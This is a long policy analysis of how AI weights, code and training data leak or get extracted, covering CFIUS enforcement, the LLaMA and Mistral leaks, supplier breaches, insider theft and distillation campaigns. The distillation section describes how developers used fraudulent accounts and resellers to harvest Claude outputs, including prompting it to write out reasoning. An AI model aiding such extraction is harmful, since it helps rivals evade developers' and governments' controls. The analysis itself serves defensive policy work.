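Britain imposed no penalty in the case of Imagination Technologies, which designs graphics processors. Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed by the Chinese state-owned China Reform Holdings, bought the company in 2017 for £550 million, and ministers imposed no conditions. In 2020 China Reform tried to put its own representatives on the board but dropped the plan after British politicians objected. Ministers could not use the National Security and Investment Act to reopen the purchase because it covers only deals completed from November 12, 2020. Political pressure stopped the board appointments, but it would do little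 to prevent a transfer of designs that nobody outside the company would see.

### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

A forced sale, the most severe remedy, reached a court for the first time in 2026. Jupiter Systems, a California company with about 30 employees, makes equipment that shows many video feeds on one wall of screens, and the American military uses it in command centers. The Chinese video-conferencing company Suirui bought Jupiter in February 2020 for $7.5 million, The Wire China reports, and did not notify CFIUS. A person familiar with the deal told the publication that Suirui thought the purchase was too small to need a filing.

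Deals that are not submitted to CFIUS get no safe harbor. CFIUS learned of Suirui's deal for Jupiter in 2024 and later proposed a mitigation agreement. Under its terms, Suirui would have been a passive owner with restricted access to Jupiter's products, data and systems, Jupiter's top executives would have had to be American citizens, and outsiders would have audited Jupiter's cybersecurity. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2026), the companies rejected the terms and stopped talking to officials. In April 2025 Treasury opened a formal review on its own initiative, and CFIUS decided that an agreement would no longer be enough.

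On July 8, 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days. Officials extended the deadline twice, the second time to February 3, 2026. Suirui still hadn't sold by then, and the Justice Department sued six days later. It was the department's first lawsuit to enforce such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026).

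The companies did not dispute the President's power to order the sale. They argued that CFIUS had denied them due process by giving them only a summary of its evidence, and that the danger could not be urgent six years after the purchase. Judge Amir Ali rejected both arguments. He held that officials had told the companies enough about their concerns for them to reply, and on May 26 he put Jupiter under a receiver, a manager who answers to the court. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) stresses that he did not require proof that Suirui had misused anything, because the risk came from its control of Jupiter.

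Suirui appealed, and the judge refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. At the beginning of July, Suirui still owned Jupiter but no longer ran it. The receiver had reported that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July.

The case shows that the government can remove a foreign owner who won't cooperate. The receiver was appointed ten and a half months after the order, and Jupiter nearly failed in the meantime. The Air Force suspended purchases, citing Trump's order. A Jupiter manager testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve a sale to an American company. Court filings describe an American bid of less than $10.5 million that Suirui turned down, although the supposed bidder's chief executive remembers only exploratory talks.

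The fund's 10% stake in an AI developer should be easier to sell, since other investors can buy the shares without taking over the company. But Suirui refused to sign a mitigation agreement and then broke a presidential order, so its case doesn't show how quickly the government could act against a party that had signed one.

### Good compliance or weak enforcement

The record leaves out a lot. The law makes most information about CFIUS reviews confidential, so eight of the nine descriptions do not include the company's name. Treasury does not publish the number of noncompliance letters, and CFIUS acknowledges that many breaches bring no penalty. The record also omits undetected breaches, which would include any successful, deliberate copying of a company's technology.

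Good compliance may partly explain why fines are rare. CFIUS fined three parties for breaches in 2024, when it was monitoring more than 240 agreements. Companies report most violations themselves, and AI developers have their own reasons for keeping their weights secret. Forgiving small mistakes also encourages other companies to report theirs.

The history of the fines suggests that their number depends more on enforcement than on how well companies behave. CFIUS issued two fines between its creation in 1975 and the end of 2022, then seven in the next two years. Companies' behavior can't have worsened that much so suddenly. Treasury had published penalty guidelines and hired staff to look for violations, and it found them. If the low numbers before 2023 reflected weak enforcement, the absence of fines in 2025 is weak evidence of good behavior, especially since officials made about half as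 many site visits that year as in 2024.

But penalties lag behind breaches, by years in T-Mobile's case. Cases from 2025 may still be in progress, and CFIUS reports that it is investigating possible failures to file, so one quiet year is weak evidence for either reading. The jump in 2023 is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the number of fines depends more on how hard officials look for breaches than on how companies behave.

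Treasury could publish, without naming anyone, how many violations companies reported, how many its own officials found and how many ended in letters. Outsiders could then see whether any violations were discovered in a year without fines.

### A deterrence sum

Whether fines deter copying depends on what the copy is worth. In an invented example, a fund paid $400 million for its shares and would lose another $100 million if the government forced it to sell them quickly. There is a 10 percent chance that officials detect, prove and punish a deliberate copy. That would be the rate if an audit caught 30 percent of breaches and CFIUS punished a third of those.

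With a 10 percent chance of a $60 million fine and a $100 million loss on the sale, the fund's expected cost is $16 million. A fund that considered only the money would copy the model if the copy were worth more than that.

| Fine | Expected cost at a 10 percent chance | Chance needed to deter theft of a copy worth $20 million | Chance needed if the copy is worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $10.5 million | 19 percent | Over 100 percent |
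| $60 million | $16 million | 12.5 percent | Over 100 percent |
| $400 million | $50 million | 4 percent | Over 100 percent |

A copy worth $20 million might be a small specialized model, or a large one that is slightly out of date. A fine the size of T-Mobile's comes close to deterring its theft, and either a larger fine or better monitoring would be enough. A copy worth $1 billion might save a rival most of the cost of developing a leading model. No fine in the table would deter that theft, even if the fund were certain of being caught. At a 10 percent chance of being caught, the total penalty would have to reach $10 billion, 25 times what the fund paid for its shares.

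The sum leaves out some consequences. Executives might go to prison for stealing trade secrets, and a fund with large holdings elsewhere in the United States could lose more than one stake. But a government that wants the model for its military won't value the copy in dollars.

Fines work better on the company, which gains nothing when its weights leak. Suppose better controls cost $3 million a year and cut the annual chance of a fined breach from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the fine is $60 million, the controls save the company an average of $2.4 million a year, slightly less than they cost. If it is $400 million, they save $16 million. Most of the published breaches seem to be of this kind, by companies that had poor procedures or missed deadlines. Larger fines would give such companies a good reason to spend more on controls, but would do much less to deter an investor that signed an agreement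 in order to steal.

### Why no remedy recalls a copy

The Jupiter order is one of the most thorough attempts on public record to get technology back. *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (Federal Register, 2025) required Suirui to stop accessing Jupiter's private source code immediately. Once it has sold Jupiter, Suirui must certify that it and its affiliates have destroyed or handed over every copy, and CFIUS can have auditors verify this at no cost to the government. But the order's right to enter premises and inspect records covers only sites in the United States, and Suirui has its headquarters in Beijing. Auditors there would need the cooperation of Suirui, and probably of the Chinese authorities.

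It is not publicly known whether Suirui has a copy of Jupiter's software code. Jupiter's former chief executive, Sidney Rittenberg Jr., told The Wire China that Suirui's founder had asked for the code and that he had refused. Jupiter's former head of sales claims that Suirui gained access to Jupiter's entire system, including the code, after replacing Rittenberg in 2024. The company's operations director swore in court that Suirui had not tried to access technical data. When lawyers asked a CFIUS official whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, she said she couldn't answer without discussing classified information.

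If the former sales chief is right, Suirui had more than a year to copy the code before the order. Selling Jupiter would end Suirui's control over future versions, but Suirui would keep any copy it had already made. A fine would penalize Suirui for copying the code and an injunction could forbid Suirui to use it, but neither would stop the copy from working.

A remediation plan can still limit how useful the leaked copy is, to a degree that depends on the asset. After a leak of source code, a company can change any passwords it contained and fix security flaws that a reader might find, though the recipient keeps the methods. After a leak of user records, it can warn the people affected, who can change their phone numbers but not their medical histories. After a leak of weights, the company can repair almost nothing, since it can't alter the recipient's file or add safeguards to it. Leaked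 weights lose value only as better models appear, which happens regardless of government action and will already have happened by the end of a three-year case like T-Mobile's.

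## Leaks of AI weights, data and code under private contracts

CFIUS's published penalties mention no AI model, so the best evidence on how weights, data and code leak comes from AI companies' own contracts with researchers, customers, suppliers and staff. Like CFIUS's record, this evidence omits copying that nobody discovered.

### Meta's LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of a language model called LLaMA. It approved applicants case by case and required them to accept the *LLaMA License Agreement*, which was personal to the recipient and allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan, so anyone could download them. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

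The license was badly suited to keeping the weights secret. It had no confidentiality clause, and it let researchers distribute copies for non-commercial research if they included the license text. A researcher who emailed the weights to a colleague at another university could have argued that the license allowed it. Posting them on 4chan was harder to defend, since most people there did not intend to use them for research.

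Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it stood by its way of releasing models. It also sent takedown requests, including one on March 20 that asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to all 403 linked copies of the project. The removals did not affect the torrent, and Meta never got the weights back.

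A takedown is also easy to contest. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that if a user objects, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. In such a suit, Meta would have had to show that it owned a copyright in the weights. It is doubtful that it did, because American copyright protects human authorship and a training program calculates the weights automatically.

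In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal questioned whether "leak" was the right word. In a letter published by Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, and asked how many researchers it had approved. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5 percent with five recipients and over 99 percent with 1,000.

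In July 2023 Meta released its next model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Fortune (2023) reported that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate license, and that nobody could use the model to improve rival language models. These terms restrict what a large, identifiable company does with the weights but let almost anyone have them.

*Life After Llama* describes how Meta kept the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark, private in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta returned to open models in August with Glimmer, a smaller series distilled from Muse Spark. Competition probably explains these later changes better than the 2023 leak does.

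### Mistral's early customer

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Others noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from the French developer Mistral and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built from Llama 2.

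Mensch left a comment under the file suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand that the file be removed. This was a sensible response to the leak of an old model, because a takedown would have drawn attention to the file without recalling the copies people had already made. It would be a poor guide for a developer whose best current model leaks.

The contract with that customer is not public. Mistral AI's current *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) treat weights as "highly confidential" and require customers who hold them to report any leak immediately. Mistral watermarks each model so that it can trace copies. When the contract ends, the customer has seven days to destroy its copies and certify that it has done so. It is unclear whether the 2024 leak prompted any of these terms.

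Two of the provisions look weaker on a close reading. Customers must protect the weights at least as well as they protect their own similar secrets, so a customer with poor security may be able to comply without improving it. For models that customers run on their own machines, separate terms from Mistral AI (2026) allow one audit a year with ten business days' notice, which is long enough for a dishonest customer to move a copy of the weights.

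Mistral also tries to bind people who never signed anything. Its research license applies to any use of a covered model "regardless of the source" of the copy, and Mistral treats use of the model as acceptance of the terms. This gives the company an argument against a business that builds a product on a leaked file. It helps much less against an anonymous user, whom Mistral would first have to find.

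### Data held by suppliers

AI developers hire outside firms to recruit the people who write and rate training examples. These firms see the developers' instructions, which can reveal what the developers want their next models to do. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that one of the largest, Scale AI, had kept documents about its work for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential. Scale responded by turning off public sharing. Google had reportedly already planned to move its work elsewhere because Meta was buying 49 percent of Scale, so it is hard to tell how much business Scale lost because of the exposure.

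In 2026, Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, was one of thousands affected when hackers tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect their software to AI services. The extortion group Lapsus$ posted what it claimed were samples of the stolen data, including workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other AI developers began reviewing their contracts.

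PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April. They allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A customer could sue Mercor under its contract, but Mercor can probably sue only the hackers, because open-source licenses normally disclaim liability.

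The breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, involved a longer chain of contracts. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that criminals had stolen billing information and access credentials. Later that month, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach the company's development systems. They took datasets and other AI-related data, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks has not announced that any model weights were taken.

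One affected customer was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. The attackers read chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its customers' workspaces, and most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular workspace, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). A Notion user had a contract with Notion, Notion had one with Fireworks, and Fireworks had one with the cloud provider. The user could not have inspected the provider's security and probably did not know the provider existed.

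### Employees who take code with them

#### Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the systems that link thousands of chips into an AI supercomputer. His employment agreement, like his colleagues', required him to keep Google's information confidential. According to the indictment summarized in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates them.

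During that time, a Chinese startup offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. In one document, the company promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that while Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's badge at Google's office to make it look as though Ding was at work.

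According to the indictment, Ding avoided detection by pasting Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In December 2023 Google noticed a separate set of uploads and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he no longer had any of its confidential information. Google checked its older logs only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The logs had recorded the earlier uploads from the start, more than a year and a half before.

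Ding had become a permanent resident in 2021, so the deemed export rule did not apply to him. A restriction based on nationality would not have covered him either if it also exempted permanent residents. A limit on uploads to personal accounts would have been more likely to stop him.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000.

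Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. The FBI had seized Ding's devices in January 2024, but nobody can rule out that another copy exists in China.

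#### Suing the new employer

When an engineer moves to a rival, the former employer often wants to sue the rival, which has more money than the engineer and might use the secrets in a product. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that eight former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or that the employees used the secrets in their new jobs, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

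xAI amended its complaint, and on June 15 Lin dismissed it again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that the second ruling turned on one engineer, Xuechen Li, whom xAI had sued separately. Because Lin dismissed the case "with prejudice", xAI cannot file it again, as Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* explains.

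The ruling shows a practical difficulty with these suits. The rival usually holds the evidence that it is using stolen code, and a plaintiff generally can't demand the rival's internal documents until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. A mitigation agreement can avoid this problem by giving a monitor the right to inspect before anyone has proved wrongdoing.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on July 10, 2026, gives more detail about the new employer's conduct, though it concerns hardware designs rather than AI models. Apple alleges that OpenAI coached departing staff on avoiding exit checks and asked job candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. Apple also accuses a former engineer of keeping a company laptop and using a login flaw to enter its network after he left, according to aicentral's *Fast And Loose*.

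Apple wants a court order that would stop OpenAI from using its confidential information. OpenAI replies that Apple has listed broad categories of hardware instead of identifying particular secrets. Berg's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple on October 14, alleging that a former employee took files about an unreleased product to Apple and gave senior managers a presentation on the product. The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple* reports that Apple investigated and found no evidence for this. No court has yet ruled on either company's claims.

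### Code published by accident

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Staff had missed a manual step in preparing a routine update, and the public package included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the code. The leak exposed about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code, according to Bloomberg's *Claude Code leak* (2026). The company found no exposure of customer data or credentials.

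A post on X linking to the code drew more than 30 million views. Anthropic sent copyright notices to GitHub, which removed thousands of copies. Some of these were projects Anthropic had not meant to target, and it withdrew most of its notices. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* reports that by then, a developer had used an AI tool to rebuild the program's main structure in Python within hours. Copyright protects the wording of code but not the ideas in it, so it is unclear whether Anthropic could have had the new version removed.

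If Anthropic had signed the model clause, the mistake would have been a breach, because paragraph 2 forbids publishing a Protected Item without consent. The clause exempts only items that were public when the parties signed, so an analyst at the fund who read the leaked code would have broken paragraph 3, even though anyone else could read it freely. The clause should also exempt items that become public later through no act of the investor or anyone working for it.

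Companies can also lose control of data they collect from their own staff. Meta had been recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. In June 2026 it paused the program after leaving sensitive data exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026).

### What caused the leaks

Some cases have more than one cause. Mercor was a supplier, for example, but it lost data because hackers broke in.

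| Cause | Cases | How much a contract can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or licensee | LLaMA, Mistral | A lot, before anyone hands over the file |
| Supplier | Scale AI, Mercor, Fireworks | A fair amount, through required controls and limits on what the supplier holds |
| Insider | Ding; the allegations by xAI, Apple and OpenAI | Some, mainly by making it easier to search and sue |
| Mistake | Claude Code, Meta's staff data, Scale AI's documents | Some, by requiring checks before release |
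| Intrusion | Mercor, Fireworks | Little, except through the victim's defenses and its duty to report |

Contracts have the most influence over customers because the developer decides whether to give them the weights. It can offer a hosted service instead, limit the number of copies, or mark each one. Customers also tend to be businesses with money and a reputation to lose. But a customer's employee, who may never have read the contract, leaked Mistral's model. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring the customer to name the few people who may open the weights.

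A developer can limit what a supplier could leak by sharing less with it and requiring it to delete what it has finished using. For example, a contract could require a labeling firm to delete finished work every month, so that a hacker who breaks in finds four weeks of ratings instead of three years' worth. This limits the loss even though the hacker isn't a party to the contract. The developer also has to ensure that the same duty binds the supplier's own suppliers, which would have mattered at Fireworks.

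Ding's case shows that a signed promise does little to stop an employee who has already decided to steal. It still helps afterwards as evidence in a trade secret case. Exit interviews and laptop returns may deter undecided employees or catch files kept through carelessness.

Threatening people can't deter them from making mistakes, but a contract can give the company a reason to automate the step that its staff forgot, as Anthropic began doing after its leak. The contract could require a program to scan each public release for source code and block any release that contains it.

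### What a company can ask for

#### Damages

A company that wins a contract claim usually gets money for the loss it can prove. Suppose eight customers who each pay $500,000 a year to license a model cancel after a leak and run the free copy. If the model would have stayed on sale for another 18 months, the developer can claim $6 million in lost fees, provided it can show that the customers left because of the leak. Meta charged researchers nothing for LLaMA, so it had no lost license fees to claim.

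The federal trade secrets law also lets an owner claim the thief's profits, or a reasonable license fee if neither losses nor profits can be proved. For willful and malicious theft, a court can add up to twice the damages. But the person who leaked the file may have little money, so it matters whether the contract makes the employer responsible. Mistral's terms for partner-served models cap Mistral's liability at a year's fees but do not cap the customer's.

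The parties can also agree in advance on a fixed sum for each leaked model. This avoids an argument over what the weights were worth, though courts generally refuse to enforce a figure that looks like a punishment instead of an estimate of the loss.

#### Injunctions

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, works well against a company that sells products in the United States, because a product built on stolen code is easy to find and a court can block its sale. The order binds only the parties and people who knowingly help them, so an injunction against the first uploader of LLaMA would not have bound the strangers who downloaded it.

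The owner also has to tell the judge which secrets to protect, and OpenAI argues that Apple has not done this. An owner cannot forbid an engineer to work for a rival merely because of what she knows. Federal law requires evidence that she threatens to misuse that knowledge, and California, where many AI developers are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

#### Deletion

Contracts and courts can require the other side to delete its copies, and a court can let a specialist search its devices. These measures are useful when a rival has received files it doesn't want, as a new employer might after hiring a careless engineer. A deletion certificate gives little assurance when the person signing it stole the files, as Ding's false statement to Google shows.

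#### Ending access

Stopping work with the other party is the fastest remedy because it doesn't require a court order. Meta could immediately stop sending work to Mercor, which protected Meta's later projects but not the data Mercor already held.

The LLaMA license ended automatically when a researcher broke it, but the downloaded weights kept working. If a Mistral customer keeps its copies after the contract ends, Mistral has to go to court.

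## Ways to gain the technology without breaking an agreement

The fund in the example could get a model nearly as good as the company's without accessing a Protected Item. It could train a model on the answers the company's model gives the public, download a free competing model, or hire people who know how to build such models. Using the company's service might also be enough. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how much time and money these other routes would take.

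### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model thousands of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. In a 2024 case described in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

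This works because a model learns from examples, and good examples are expensive to produce. The student's developer pays only for the teacher's answers, not for the chips, failed experiments and human ratings behind them, which the teacher's developer has already paid for. Worked solutions also show the steps, so a student that trains on many of them can learn to take similar steps on new problems. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group, told Reuters that reasoning is much harder to teach than correct output, according to TechRadar.

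Distillers therefore try to get the reasoning as well as the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked the company's Claude models to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which can replace some of the human feedback a developer would otherwise have to buy.

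Distillation requires little text. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025. At four characters a token, that is 16 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the two-terabyte weights file in the earlier example. The company in that example sends its customers 250 times as much text every day. Egress limits don't help here, because the company intends to send its model's answers to customers.

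Distillation copies a model's abilities only partly, though. R1 answered 71.5 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, while models distilled from it with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion weights answered 62.1, 49.1 and 33.8 percent correctly. A distiller also needs its own chips, and usually has to let the student model learn by trial and error before it reasons well across many subjects. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power needed to get close to the best models several times over, but probably by less than the roughly tenfold gap in computing power between many Chinese developers and the leaders.

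### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers.

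In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China-based groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He added that the resulting abilities might not last as developers got better at detecting the practice (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The largest accusation came in June, when Anthropic told lawmakers in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, so a daily limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign.

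On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had already named. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They believe DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure leaves out what it spent on distilled data. They concluded that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

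A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. The technique is indeed standard. Anthropic describes it as legitimate and widely used, and American developers distill their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling other companies' models without permission and through false accounts. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use ends and organized collection begins.

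#### How much of China's progress it explains

One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

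Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is a useful test of how much distillation contributes, because the agencies accuse Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges for its Kimi models. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, concluded in his newsletter Interconnects that distillation contributed relatively little at most. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over its previous generation to changes in the model's design and training. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also thinks distillation alone can't explain K3, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. His view carries some weight because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest in blaming distillation.

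Distillation clearly helped, but nobody outside the companies can measure by how much. K3 suggests that it doesn't explain everything, and that Chinese models wouldn't stall if American developers blocked the accounts.

### Why a ban on distillation seldom reaches the distiller

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. These terms bind whoever opened the account, which is often a reseller. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes a gray market that sells access to American models in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, and others provide foreign phone numbers or forged identity documents. If a check requires a live person, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit one.

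Resellers use servers called "transfer stations" to pass on customers' questions and hide where they came from. Their prices can be 70 to 90 percent below the official price, partly because some stations sell logs of the questions and answers to Chinese model developers. A developer that buys those logs gets them without opening an account or accepting any terms. When Anthropic bans a reseller's account, another replaces it.

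A mitigation agreement can restrict the fund more effectively, because the fund has signed it. The model clause doesn't cover ordinary answers to customers, which aren't Protected Items. An extra sentence could read: "The Investor shall not train a model on the outputs of the Company's models, or obtain such outputs from anyone else for that purpose." The fund would also have to disclose the models its affiliates train and let a monitor test them.

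Banning both copying and distillation would make the tests described earlier more useful, because the agency would have less need to establish which one made two models alike. The fund could still argue that its model picked up the company's answers from public websites. The ban also wouldn't cover a laboratory in the fund's home country that has no connection with the fund.

The remaining options are open to developers and the government. The September advisory suggests that developers subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that innocent customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and never know. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends trade blacklisting followed by sanctions, because blocking accounts costs the distillers almost nothing. Blacklisting alone may not be enough.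 The Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in January 2025, and the agencies say Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from American models by mid-2026.

### Published weights

An agreement can keep the company's weights from the fund, but it can't stop an unrelated developer from publishing weights that do the same job. The fund can then lawfully download those. Copying the company's weights would still be a breach, but the agreement no longer keeps much capability from the fund.

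Estimates of how soon this happens depend on who measures it. For each open model, Sebastian Raschka finds the first closed model that scored as high on a fixed benchmark index, then counts the days between their releases. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes his results in Japanese. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. By December 3, 2026, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

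Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for January to May 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity in an October estimate. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be closer to the gap a user would notice.

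Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, said that most people who have the largest open models can't run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader. The hardware requirement would stop a small business, but a fund with $400 million to invest could rent the machines.

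The supply of open models could also shrink. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, although President Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI in July. If the best models stopped being free to download, a ban on transferring the company's weights would matter more.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at chokepoints, where a government can block something a rival needs. The weights file is no longer one of them. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) also defends export controls and names chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and model know-how as chokepoints. The first three are physical goods, which officials can count and stop at a border, and the November chip-access rule extends control to some rented chips. An agreement with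 one AI developer has little influence over any of these chokepoints except the developer's own know-how.

### Know-how

An engineer can share knowledge about training a model without moving a file that a server could log. Much of the most useful knowledge is about which ideas failed, and an engineer can pass that on in one word.

Suppose a laboratory linked to the fund has ten ideas for improving its next model, only one of which works, and that testing each idea costs $2 million. If it tests them in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average to find the one that works. If one of the company's engineers nods when the right idea comes up over dinner, the laboratory needs only one test and saves about $9 million, with nothing recorded in the transfer logs.

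Even without such a hint, knowing that something is possible may be enough to persuade rivals to look for the method. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Secrecy about methods still delays rivals, because even a developer that understands a new method has to train a model with it, which may take three months, and most have to run their own experiments first.

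An agreement can reach some of the ways in which know-how moves:

- **Hiring.** The agreement could forbid the fund and its affiliates to recruit people from a short list of the company's research staff for a year. This would make a move easier to prove than a conversation, but antitrust law limits no-hire deals, and an engineer can join an unconnected rival.
- **Joint research.** Partners have to tell each other what works, so restricting files while allowing a shared project achieves little. The agreement could limit joint work to listed topics, such as medical uses of a finished model, and keep training methods out of it.
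- **Support.** A technician who helps a customer run a model faster may explain how the developer built it. The company can route requests through a written ticket system and give support staff only the information they need for the task.

These limits work best where the company controls the meeting or the task. They do little once an engineer leaves, because she takes her skills with her even if she takes no files.

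### Remote use

Some investors and customers want to use a model without having a copy of it. A fund that wants help reading company accounts needs only a login, as does a ministry that wants to translate documents. The gray market Qian describes serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI developers, and most of them only want answers.

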